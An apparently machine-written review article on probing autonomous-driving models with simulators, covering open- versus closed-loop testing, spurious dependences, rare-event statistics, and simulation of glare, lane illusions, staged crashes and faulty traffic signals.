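# Probing driving models with simulated scenes: rare events, visual realism and causal evidence

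## Driving simulators and what it means to probe a model with them

A driving simulator is a computer program that tracks a virtual road scene, generates what a car's sensors would record in it, and moves the car according to the commands it receives. Developers of automated cars use simulators to train driving software and to test it before it reaches a public road. A narrower use is to probe a trained model, which means giving it chosen inputs and measuring its outputs or internal activations to learn what it relies on. Simulators suit this work because they can stage rare events, which matter for safety but seldom appear in recordings of real driving, such as a child running out between parked cars. They can also change one thing in a scene, such as the colour of a van, and leave the rest the same.

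Artificial road images are almost as old as neural networks that drive. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a road-following network that took in a 30 by 32 pixel camera image and a coarser image from a laser range finder, and produced a steering direction. Real road images were hard to collect in enough variety, and changing the camera's orientation would have meant collecting them all again, so Pomerleau built a generator of simulated roads and trained the network on 1,200 of its images. The network then steered a converted van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the Carnegie Mellon campus at half a metre per second. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built *CARLA*, the open-source simulator behind much of the later research, because the open racing simulators of the time had no pedestrians, junctions or traffic rules, and commercial games with good graphics gave researchers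 little control over the scene.

### What a driving model takes in and puts out

A driving model receives some mix of camera images, laser range measurements (lidar), radar, the car's own speed, a map, and a route instruction such as "turn left at the next junction". Some models output steering, throttle and brake commands directly. According to Guan, Liu and colleagues' survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), most research models now output a trajectory, which is a planned path for the next few seconds. A separate controller turns that path into pedal and wheel movements. A tester can check a trajectory directly against the drivable area or the positions of other cars, whereas the effect of a steering command depends on the car's speed. The controller can, however, hide weaknesses in the model.

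A modular system divides the work among separate parts. Perception finds lanes and objects, prediction estimates where the objects will go, planning picks a path, and control follows it. Each part passes on something a person can read, such as a box around a pedestrian. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines the alternative, an end-to-end system, as a fully differentiable program that runs from raw sensor data to a plan or control commands. "Differentiable" means that training can send the error in the final driving output back through the whole program and adjust every part at once. Guan and colleagues point out that many end-to-end systems still contain object lists or bird's-eye maps, which the network learns along with everything else.

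With a modular system, a tester can trace a fault to perception or planning. If the tester deletes a pedestrian from a scene and the system drives exactly as before, the tester can check whether the perception module had ever reported the pedestrian. An end-to-end system may expose only its trajectory. A jointly trained network may also rely on the car's own motion or the route signal and make little use of the camera, a risk that Guan and colleagues single out. The system under test, meaning the model or the part of it being examined with its weights fixed, can be all of the driving software or one module.

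### One step of a simulation

A simulation advances in short time steps, with ten per simulated second in one of the first CARLA experiments. A simulated scene might show a car approaching a van at dusk, with a pedestrian about to step out from behind the van.

1. The simulator holds a scene state, sₜ: the position, heading and speed of every road user, the colour of each traffic light, the height of the sun, the amount of rain.
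2. The renderer computes from that state what a camera at a given spot on the car would record. The result is the observation, oₜ = R(sₜ). Renderers range from game engines to scenes learned from real recordings.
3. The driving model receives the observation, usually with the car's speed and a route instruction, and returns an action, aₜ = π(oₜ). In CARLA the action comes down to numbers for steering, throttle and brake, with −1 for full left and 1 for full right.
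4. A physics model works out how the car moves under that action, while traffic code moves the pedestrian. Together they give the next state, sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ), and the loop starts again with the car a little slower and the pedestrian a little further into the road.

A tester can change s or R while keeping the model π the same. Moving the pedestrian half a metre changes s, while drawing the same street in flat colours without reflections changes only R. An intervention sets one scene variable to a chosen value while the tester holds the others fixed or randomises them. Two scenes that differ only in one chosen respect form a matched pair.

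In CARLA, a server runs and renders the world, while a client program sets the weather, the number of cars and pedestrians, and the positions of the cameras. A seed (a starting number for the random choices) lets the tester repeat the same traffic. CARLA also provides the exact location of every moving object and, for each pixel, its distance and the class of thing it belongs to, which no real camera gives. With this information, a tester can give a planner perfect perception and see whether the planner's errors persist.

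Repeated runs of the same simulated test can end differently, as Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a mapping of 235 studies. Running each scene in a matched pair only once therefore gives weak evidence, because the tester does not know how much the output varies when the scene stays the same.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

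An open-loop test cuts the loop after the third step. The model receives a fixed series of observations, often from a road log (a recording of sensor data and vehicle behaviour from real driving), and its actions have no effect on later states. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the same definition. The model is usually scored on how far its trajectory is from the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what it receives next. For example, if it brakes late, the pedestrian is closer in the next frame. For safety reasons, closed-loop testing is mostly done in simulation. Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes with one edge case built into each, is now the default closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end models, according to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026).

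Open-loop scores take little compute and are easy to reproduce, but they can mislead. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car merging into a turning lane. Merging now and merging later may both be fine, but the score penalises whichever option the human driver did not take. Open-loop scores also don't measure how small errors carry the car further and further off course.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published open-loop and closed-loop results. Across seven models, the rank correlation between open-loop distance error and closed-loop driving score was −0.36, where −1 would be perfect prediction. With so few models, this is statistically indistinguishable from zero. UniAD had the smallest distance error but the second-worst driving score. A newer open-loop score from the NAVSIM benchmark predicted driving score much better,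 with a correlation of 0.90 across eight models. It combines collisions, departures from the drivable area, progress along the route and other measures. Both samples are small, and the numbers come from other papers, where settings may have differed.

Researchers disagree about which tests count as open-loop and which as closed-loop. Wang and colleagues classify NAVSIM as open-loop because it replays the recorded traffic whatever the car does and scores a single four-second trajectory, while Chen and colleagues list it among closed-loop benchmarks. If the criterion is whether the model's actions change its next input, Wang and colleagues are right.

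Open-loop testing is more useful for probing a model than for measuring its driving skill. A tester can feed both frames of a matched pair to the same model and attribute any difference in output to the one feature that was changed. In closed loop, the first difference in braking changes every later frame, so after a few seconds the two runs differ in many ways. A closed-loop run can instead show whether the model's dependence on that feature changes how the car drives.

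### Training on synthetic images and probing with them

Synthetic images can be used to train a driving model or to probe it. Training changes the model's weights, and the images are good if the resulting model drives well. In probing, the weights stay fixed, and the images are good if the tester can learn something definite about what caused a change in the output. ALVINN's 1,200 artificial roads were training data. In what would now be considered a probe, Pomerleau also kept the normal camera image but replaced the range finder's input with a constant image that contained no obstacles, and saw no noticeable decline in driving. So the network did not need the range image to steer on that kind of road. He expected the network to need it off the road, where there would be obstacles to avoid.

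The first CARLA experiments show how much the conclusions from a simulator test depend on what the tester changes. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a model to imitate human drivers in one virtual town under four kinds of weather, then tested it with its weights fixed. On the hardest task, finding a destination among moving cars and pedestrians, it completed 83% of episodes in the familiar town and weather, 82% in the same town under unfamiliar weather, and 38% in an unfamiliar town under familiar weather. The weather result is fairly easy to interpret, at least for the two new weather settings they tried. The town result is harder to interpret because the street layout, textures and building models all changed together. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the дrop to training in only one town, which is plausible but does not identify which of these changes caused it. Causal clarity, meaning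 how surely one can attribute a change in the output to the one thing changed in the scene, was therefore low in the town comparison, even though every image came from the same simulator.

### When a dependence is spurious

A driving model's output depends on many features of a scene, and most of these dependences are what a developer wants. A tester can classify each feature by whether the output depends on it and whether it is relevant to the right driving decision. When a model brakes for a pedestrian, both are true, and the dependence is causal in the sense that matters to a tester. When the output depends on an irrelevant feature, the dependence is spurious and is often called a shortcut. A model can also fail to respond to a relevant feature, such as a red light.

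A feature can cause a model's behavior and still be spurious. If repainting a billboard makes a model slow down, the billboard causes the slowing, in the sense that changing one changes the other. It is spurious because it has no link to any good reason to slow down.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car waiting at a red light. In many training frames, the light is red, the speed is zero and the driver is braking, so a network can predict braking equally well from the light or the speed. When the light turns green, a network that relies on the speed stays stopped. A matched pair of scenes, showing the same stationary car in the same street with a red light in one and a green light in the other, can distinguish the two networks. The example also shows that the second question has to name a decision as well as a feature, because the car's speed is relevant to how hard to brake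 for an obstacle but is not a reason to stay stopped at a green light.

Such a shortcut may not be visible in ordinary test scores, and may even raise them. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, and no image of the road, matched the best open-loop results on nuScenes, a widely used set of road logs. Pomerleau had already guarded against a similar shortcut. One of ALVINN's inputs indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and one of its outputs had to indicate the same for the current image. Since the answer rarely changes between images, the network could have learned to copy the input to the output, so he set that input at random early in training.

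Definitions in the wider machine-learning literature are close to the two questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a shortcut as a model's reliance on spurious features instead of relevant ones. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, calls a feature spurious if it accompanies a class without causing it and the classifier uses it. The older statistical term, spurious correlation, describes only the data. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which vary together because both follow the phase of the moon; altering the tide would not brighten the night. A model may not have learned such a correlation even if its data contain it, so the first question needs an experiment on the model itself.

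The answer to the second question comes from traffic law, physics and judgement, which no simulator can replace, and some cases are unclear. If a lorry is hiding a traffic light, a row of stationary cars in the next lane is decent evidence that the light is red, and a careful human driver would use it. *Spawrious* argues that spurious features are not always harmful, since people use context too, but that they become harmful when the context alone is enough to trigger the prediction.

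### Four kinds of fidelity

Lambertenghi and colleagues define fidelity as how accurately a model represents selected properties of the thing it stands for. Because fidelity concerns selected properties, a simulator can be accurate in one respect and crude in another.

| Kind of fidelity | What should match the real scene | A simple version | A detailed version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | What the camera or lidar records | Plain surfaces, few light effects | Photorealistic rendering with shadows and reflections |
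| Geometry | The shape, size and position of roads and objects | A flat 2D layout | 3D models to scale, with lanes taken from detailed maps |
| Vehicle motion | How the car responds to steering and braking | A "bicycle model", which merges each pair of wheels into one | A body of several masses on springs over four wheels |
| Behaviour of road users | How others move and react | A fixed rule for following the car in front | Models learned from recorded traffic |

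Only the first row concerns visual fidelity, meaning how closely the simulated sensor images match what a real camera would record in the same scene. "Simplified graphics" means reducing that fidelity while leaving the other three rows unchanged. The testing literature usually uses "simplified simulator" differently. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) describes low-fidelity simulators as ones that typically replace the sensors with the true state of the scene and approximate the car's motion. In its emergency-braking test, the detailed version ran on lidar and rigid-body physics, while the simple version gave the driving software the correct positions of obstacles and used a bicycle model, which made each test 1.8 times faster. Because such a simulator produces no camera images, it can test a planner but cannot show what a camera-based model relies on. If its results disagree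 with those of a detailed simulator, the cause may have nothing to do with graphics.

The fidelity a test needs depends on its purpose. *Simulation to Reality* (2025) observes that a bicycle model can be enough for some experiments. SUMO, a traffic-flow simulator, does not model a vehicle's surroundings in detail. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners, one of whom considered pure software simulation sufficient for some functions but unable to expose hardware faults and delays.

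Scoring each part of a scene separately makes such choices easier to judge. The benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025) rebuilds real junctions inside CARLA and rates its copies by element: 100% agreement for the timing and state of traffic lights, 92% similarity for vehicles, 91% for lanes and 50% for surrounding buildings. A single overall score would not show that the buildings match poorly. The poor match matters only if the system under test uses buildings, which a tester can check by changing the buildings and nothing else.

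## Why recorded driving holds too few rare events

A company with a test fleet can use its recordings of thousands of real junctions without the work of rebuilding them in a simulator, but those recordings contain few of the events a tester most wants to see. Recording more driving would capture more of these events, and simple statistics can estimate how much driving that would take, but some of what a tester needs would still be missing.

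### How much a clean record proves

Suppose each mile of driving carries the same small, independent chance p of a certain kind of failure. The probability of driving n miles without one is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians use this value as the 95% upper confidence bound on p and call the result the rule of three. After a million miles without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about three per million miles.

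In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research institute RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning to estimate how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety relative to human drivers. They took their benchmarks from 2013 US road statistics.

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
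| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate below the human one, if the car is really 20% better | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

Measuring a rate takes far more driving than bounding it, because the tester has to wait for failures to happen. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which would require 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 400 years to cover that distance. The figure in the last row also assumes the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, the required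 distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes that billions of miles are needed. He calculates that fleets in California, the United States and China would need only millions of miles to show with 95% confidence that they meet a target for fatal crashes, while a fleet in Sweden, where fatal crashes are already very rare, would need 1.9 billion. The disagreement is partly about what needs to be proved. Kalra and Paddock's figure for a record without deaths is also in the millions, and they reach billions only for estimating the fatality rate precisely or proving an improvement.

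Fleets have also grown. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, reports more than 200 million in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). That is more than every figure in the table for injuries and crashes, but less than every figure for deaths. A fair comparison would also need a human benchmark from the kinds of road Waymo uses, whereas Kalra and Paddock's covers all driving in the country.

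The assumption that miles are independent can also fail. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), warns that a power cut could leave many robotaxis needing help from the same remote staff at once. A fleet that drives millions of miles in a year without a power cut gathers almost no evidence about how it would handle one.

### Low sun and a pedestrian

Recorded driving contains even fewer cases of two particular conditions occurring together. Suppose strong low sun covers 1% of miles and a pedestrian steps out in front of the car once every 10,000 miles. If the two are independent, they coincide on average once every million miles (0.01 × 0.0001), and a million-mile log has a 37% chance of containing no such encounter.

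A simulator can stage the encounter on every run. After 400 runs, the margin of error on the failure rate is at most 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or about 5 percentage points. If the model passes all 400 runs, the rule of three again gives an upper bound on the failure rate, this time 0.75% of encounters. Cars would have to drive about 400 million miles to meet 400 such encounters on the road, which would take Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 about 18 years.

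This holds only if the runs vary as real encounters do, for instance in the pedestrian's distance and walking speed and the height of the sun. Repeating the same scene 400 times would mostly measure how much the simulator varies from run to run. The result is also a failure rate for simulated encounters, which may differ from the rate on real streets.

A very large fleet can record many events that occur once in a million miles. If Waymo's 200 million miles resembled the example, they would contain about 200 encounters, enough to estimate a failure rate to within about 7 percentage points if the software had stayed the same throughout. But if the event must also happen on a wet road, and an independent 1% of miles are wet, the expected number drops to two.

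### The curse of rarity

Rare events are hard to learn from as well as hard to count. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that safety-critical events are so infrequent that most driving data contain almost no information about them. They distinguish this problem from the older "curse of dimensionality", which also affects driving. The number of possible situations grows so fast with the number of variables that any data set covers them thinly.

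Their argument concerns the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts a network's weights. Training estimates it by averaging a contribution X from each of n samples:

μ₁ = (1/n) Σ Xᵢ

Liu and Feng divide the samples into ordinary driving, whose contributions average out to zero, and a small share ρ of critical events, which carry the real signal. A second estimate, μ₂, sets every ordinary contribution to zero and keeps the rest. Both are right on average, but the ordinary samples add noise to the first. If the typical size of a contribution is the same in ordinary and critical samples, then

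Var(μ₁) ≥ Var(μ₂) / ρ

If ρ is one in a million, the ordinary estimate has at least a million times the variance. This result depends heavily on the assumption of equal size, which Liu and Feng defend mainly for the start of training, when the weights are still random. A network that already handles ordinary traffic well may get only small contributions from it, which would make the increase in variance smaller.

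Developers could keep only the critical events, but they would have to find them first. According to Liu and Feng, the network has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing as well as from crashes. In a crash recording, the seconds before the danger arose may be useless. Importance sampling, which draws rare cases more often and then corrects for this, can become extremely noisy when a scene has many variables.

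Fleet operators have the same problem. Tech Brew reported in February 2026 that the robotaxi company Motional says less than 1% of the data its fleet collects is helpful. Motional has built a machine-learning system to search for the helpful data.

Koopman adds that the distribution of events has a heavy tail, meaning that it contains a huge number of different events, each very unlikely, whose combined risk is too large to ignore. He compares training on driving data to studying a million lottery tickets, which would probably not include a single grand prize. He also defines an edge case as something missing from the training data, however common it is on the road. By that definition, a winter coat is an edge case for a model trained only in summer, and glare is one for a model trained without it.

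### What more miles cannot fix

Longer road logs would still have some shortcomings, partly because conditions on real roads are correlated. The sun is low only near sunrise and sunset, which for much of the year are also commuting hours, and it shines into a forward camera only when the car is heading roughly towards it. Recordings with glare will therefore tend to have heavier traffic than recordings without it, and will come from particular streets and directions of travel.

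Suppose, for example, that a model fails in 2% of pedestrian encounters in heavy traffic and 1% in light traffic, and that glare has no effect on it. If 80% of the encounters with glare happen in heavy traffic, against 30% of those without, the log will show a failure rate of 1.8% with glare and 1.3% without, so glare will look harmful. Traffic is a confounder, a factor that varies along with the suspected cause and also affects the result. Recording ten times as many miles on the same roads would leave the gap at half a percentage point and make the tester more confident in the wrong explanation.

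A tester can correct for traffic by comparing encounters with equally heavy traffic, but only if the log records how heavy it was and contains enough encounters of each kind. Some combinations never occur, however much driving is recorded. For example, a car heading west at eight in the morning never has the sun in front of it. On an eastbound street, the tester can compare sunny mornings with cloudy ones, but clouds also soften the shadows and may bring rain. In a simulator, the tester can run every combination of glare and traffic, which is called a factorial test.

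Crash statistics have the same weakness. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. They warn against adding these figures to conclude that the three caused 53.5% of fatal crashes, because a factor can be present without causing the crash and several can be present at once.

A log also records only what followed the action the driver or the car took. If the driver brakes and the pedestrian crosses safely, the recording contains no evidence of what would have happened without braking. Kalra and Paddock describe a common case from road testing, in which a trained operator takes over just before a likely failure and engineers work out afterwards whether the car would have crashed on its own. The engineers do this with a model of the street and of how other people would have reacted. Waymo considers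 open-loop replay insufficient because the recorded traffic cannot react to the car.

With enough miles, a tester might find another recording in which someone faced the same situation and didn't brake, but comparing the two drivers would bring confounding back in. The second driver may have kept going because the pedestrian was further away or had made eye contact.

### Glare, standing water and roadworks

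A current US investigation illustrates these problems. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, began examining crashes of Teslas using Full Self-Driving, a camera-only driver-assistance system that a driver must supervise. The system allegedly fails to notice when glare, fog or dust has degraded its view, and so fails to warn the driver in time. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed the preliminary stage and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, listing nine crashes, one of them fatal (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In other crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the system had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

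Tesla told NHTSA that an update to its detection of poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes. It also said that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes these limits could have led to under-reporting. So a company can have a huge number of recordings and still not know how many relevant events they contain.

In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for more evidence in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which described glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common during driving. Crashes in these conditions are rare, however. To calculate a failure rate from nine crashes, an investigator would need to know how many miles the cars had driven in poor visibility without crashing. NHTSA asked for mileage by month, driving mode and vehicle model, but those figures would not separate miles driven in glare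 from miles driven in clear weather. It also asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and a controlled test can measure directly how that distance differs between conditions.

Another of its questions was whether a newer way of processing camera data, which Tesla calls direct photon counting, would have improved detection in each crash. Investigators can't determine this from logs alone, because the logs show only how each car performed with the software it was running. The investigation was still open in October 2026, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reported that it covered an estimated 3.2 million vehicles.

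DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese column, reports that Waymo recalled its cars twice in two months over ordinary features of the road, despite its much larger autonomous mileage. In May 2026 the company recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because some could not avoid standing water. In late June it recalled 3,871 because some might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at high speed.

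According to DoNews, the cars in the June recall might have failed to recognise the closed zone, or they might have prioritised avoiding some other risk. The first would be mainly a perception fault and the second a planning fault, but they would look alike from outside the car. A tester could tell them apart by giving the planner perfect perception of the cones and barriers.

Finding a failure on the road also doesn't guarantee that developers can fix it. Koopman points to a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. DoNews reports research by Feng's group in which safety training improved a driving model in some scenarios and made it worse in others. Developers therefore have to test many situations besides the one that went wrong after each fix, and waiting for all of them to recur on the road would take far too long.

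### What only the road can supply

Road logs do have an advantage over any simulator because they contain things nobody thought to model. Koopman's examples include chairs that people leave in the street to reserve parking spaces, and a stop sign where cars wait for fighter jets to cross. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew about a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. A hand-built simulator has only the objects and behaviours its makers put in, and a learned one depends on its training data.

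Waymo nevertheless writes that closed-loop simulation lets it discover some of the rarest events before its cars meet them. It doesn't say how many it has found this way, but the claim is plausible for new combinations of familiar things, which Koopman considers an important class of edge case. He describes a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A simulator can generate both scenes from the same parts, but only if someone has realised that it matters whether the pole is fixed and has made that a variable.

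Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data lacked rain and construction zones. A tester who suspects a fault like that can easily change the colour of a coat in a simulated scene to check for it. Knowing which faults to suspect is harder, and surprises in road logs are a good source of ideas.

Logs also show how often events happen. In the example of the pedestrian in low sun, 400 simulated runs could estimate how often the model fails in the encounter, but only logs could show that the encounter happens once in a million miles. If pedestrians stepped out three times as often during the hours of low sun, the true rate would be three in a million miles, and the same simulated failure rate would mean three times as many failures on the road.

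## How glare, crashes and faulty signals are generated and searched

A tester who wants to run 400 versions of a pedestrian encounter in low sun needs a simulator that can produce glare and a method for choosing the versions. Tests with staged crashes or faulty signals likewise require a simulator that can produce them and a method for choosing their versions.

### Glare

To create a glare scene, the tester sets the sun's height and compass direction. Sunlight can reach the lens directly or reflect off a wet road or shiny surface, and *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) warns that such reflections can make lane markings impossible to detect. The simulator therefore has to model the road's reflectivity accurately, as well as the sun's position.

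Inside the camera, some light scatters off the lens and the housing and lands on pixels that should have received light from something else. Cameras on automated cars suffer more from this than high-end cameras do, according to *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), because cost and size limits lead to simpler lenses without anti-glare coatings. In simplified form, one pixel records

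pixel value = min(M, t × (L + V))

where L is the light from the object, V is the scattered light, t is the exposure time and M is the highest value the sensor can register.

Suppose that with t = 1 and M = 255, a pedestrian's dark coat gives a value of 20 and the wall behind it gives 60, three times as bright. If scattered sunlight adds 120 to both, they become 140 and 180, and the wall is only 1.3 times as bright. If it adds 240, both values exceed 255, the sensor saturates and the pedestrian vanishes from the image. A camera with automatic exposure responds by shortening t. At half the exposure, the coat and the wall become 130 and 150. The pedestrian is visible again, but the difference in brightness between the coat and the wall is half what it was originally, and a second pedestrian in a shaded doorway has become darker.

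Common simulators compute some of these stages from physics and paint others onto the finished picture. CARLA divides them roughly as follows.

| Stage | What CARLA does | Modelled or painted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sun position | Lights the scene from a chosen height and direction | Modelled |
| Scattering in the lens | Adds bloom (a glow around bright areas) and lens flares at a strength the tester sets | Painted |
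| Saturation | Squeezes bright light into the image's range with a film-like curve | Approximated, without the limits of a particular sensor |
| Exposure control | Adjusts brightness over time with a routine that imitates the human eye | Partly modelled |

CARLA's documentation page *Cameras and sensors* lists bloom, lens flares and automatic exposure among the effects that the simulator applies to make the image feel more realistic. An off-road simulator in *A Systematic Digital Engineering Approach to Verification & Validation* (2025) similarly adds bloom and exposure in a final processing step, although its sun and sky are physically based.

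Some tests simulate glare much more crudely. *Lost in Fog* (2026), which tested driving models that process language as well as images, multiplied the brightness of the whole image by 0.4 to represent tunnel entry and by 1.6 to represent direct sun glare. At 1.6, the coat and the wall in the example become 32 and 96. The wall is still three times as bright as the coat, so the pedestrian stands out as well as before. The test also applied the same change to every camera, although a low sun shines into only some of them. A model that passes tolerates a brighter image but could still fail in real glare.

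A tester can replace the painted glow with a measured one. *VisionSIM* (2026) pointed an infrared flashlight at a sensor's receiver, recorded how a single point of light spread across the image at 49 positions, and interpolated between them. CARLA's current camera code, *SceneCaptureSensor.cpp* (2026), has a setting for the pattern that bloom uses, so a tester could try loading a measured pattern there, but a single pattern would miss how glare changes across the lens. *SOLAS* (2025) instead traces rays through a simulated lens, but it measured the resulting loss of sharpness, not the effect of scattered sunlight.

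Automatic exposure also complicates matched pairs, because it changes the brightness of the whole image when the tester moves the sun into view. Real cameras do this too, so the tester should leave it on when studying glare as a whole and turn it off when studying scattering alone. IAMAI's *Supported imaging/capture camera customizations* explains that setting the minimum and maximum brightness to the same value disables automatic exposure in the simulator Project AirSim. According to comments in the CARLA code, a new camera starts from a default exposure and, without intervention, takes seconds to adapt. But in the current version the exposure settles by the second image, so testers should discard the first.

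*Robust Glare Detection* (2021) notes that how glare looks depends on the camera, its shutter speed and its exposure level. A failure rate measured in glare therefore applies only to the combination of driving model and camera that was tested.

### Shadows and reflections that resemble lane markings

Low sun can mislead a model without blinding its camera, for instance when a fence casts a shadow that looks like a painted line. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built the LanEvil++ benchmark from 94 editable CARLA scenes containing 14 kinds of misleading feature. They chose the kinds using American and British crash records, how often each appears in road recordings, and the failures of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system used in real cars.

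Each basic scene has an unaltered version and between one and ten altered versions, with five levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues trained seven lane detectors on 40,000 clean simulated images and tested them on another 50,292. Accuracy is the share of lane points that a detector places within 20 pixels of the correct position. The F1 score is calculated from whole lanes and falls when a detector misses real lanes or reports false ones. The drops below are averages over the seven detectors, calculated from the published results.

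| Group | Examples | Drop in accuracy (points) | Drop in F1 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road damage | Cracks, repairs, tyre marks | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Traffic obstruction | Vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Shadow | Shadows of fences, rails, wires | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflection | Sun or streetlights on a wet road | 6.9 | 13.4 |

Shadows reduced accuracy the most, and Zhang and colleagues call them the most disruptive group, but reflections reduced F1 slightly more. At the highest severity, accuracy fell by 19 points and F1 by 34. The obstruction figures mean something different from the others because vehicles and pedestrians hide the markings, so a detector can miss a lane without mistaking anything else for one.

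Zhang and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests on eight scenes, five times each, and counted an error when the car moved more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds. In the road-damage scenes, OpenPilot made this error in 92% of frames, and tyre marks led it into a wall. LMDrive, a driving model that takes language instructions, had an error rate of 77.5% with the misleading features and 11.25% without them. The difference is large, although 11.25% can't be a simple share of the 40 runs, since that would be 4.5 runs.

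Zhang and colleagues tested how natural the images looked by showing 100 people on a university campus 150 simulated and 150 real images for three seconds each. On a five-point scale, the simulated images scored 3.89 and the real ones 3.98. But people may overlook differences that matter to a detector. A detector trained on TuSimple, a set of real highway images, had an F1 score of 97% on real test images and 48% on LanEvil++. The misleading features themselves cause part of that drop, but the full drop is far larger than those in the table.

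The team also rebuilt four routes on a tabletop course, using adjustable lamps to cast shadows and textured patches to imitate road damage. A small robot running one of the lane detectors completed 32 of 40 runs without the shadows and patches, and 9 of 40 with them. The effect therefore also appeared with a physical camera, although the robot moved at only 0.2 metres per second.

### Staging a crash

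A tester can describe many dangerous situations with a few numbers. In a cut-in, another car moves into the lane ahead at a distance g while travelling Δv slower than the car under test. If the other car then holds its speed and the system under test reacts after a delay τ, the steady braking needed to avoid a collision is

a = Δv² / (2 × (g − τΔv))

With a gap of 10 metres, a speed difference of 5 metres per second and a delay of half a second, the required deceleration is a gentle 1.7 metres per second squared. With the same delay, a gap of 8 metres and a difference of 10 metres per second, it is 16.7, about twice what ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road. By varying only g and Δv, the tester can create scenes ranging from routine driving to a certain crash.

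A simulated pedestrian who crosses the road needs a starting point, a walking speed and a trigger. If the pedestrian always sets off ten seconds into the run, a slow car will arrive after the crossing is over. Starting the pedestrian when the car is two seconds from the crossing point avoids this and gives different models a comparable encounter.

Crash reports are another source of scenarios. A police report may contain a sketch of the road, an account of who turned or braked, and a description of the damage. The tester recreates the road in simulation, places the vehicles and tries different speeds until they collide at the reported location. The model under test then replaces one of the drivers. Reports rarely give speeds from second to second, so a single report usually fits many scenarios. The model may also approach the junction so differently that no conflict arises. That counts in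 its favour if it slowed down for a hidden side road, but not if it only set off late.

Adversarial road users choose their actions as the simulation runs. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to control the eight cars nearest an automated car on a simulated three-lane highway. Every tenth of a second, each car could change lanes in either direction or choose one of 31 accelerations, giving the eight cars more than a trillion possible combinations of actions. The network received 20 points for causing a crash and nothing otherwise. In one resulting crash, the automated car swerved away from a car that cut in front of it and hit a vehicle in the next lane, and in another, three cars boxed it in.

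The second crash shows the value of an adversary, because few people would have scripted it. But rewarding the adversary only for crashes doesn't make the other cars drive like people. Generative simulators such as Waymo's World Model instead produce rare scenes from patterns learned from data.

### Faulty signals

A tester can easily simulate a dark traffic light by switching off its lamps. Traffic law determines the right response, and many US states require drivers to treat the junction as an all-way stop. The other simulated cars have to follow the same rule. If they are programmed to respond only to red lamps, they may drive straight through, and the test will measure how the model copes with reckless traffic.

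Showing a flashing light requires a sequence of images. At one flash per second and ten images per second, the lamp is off in about five consecutive images. A model that processes each image separately cannot distinguish these from images of a dark signal, although in the United States flashing red means stop and then proceed when clear, and flashing yellow means proceed with caution.

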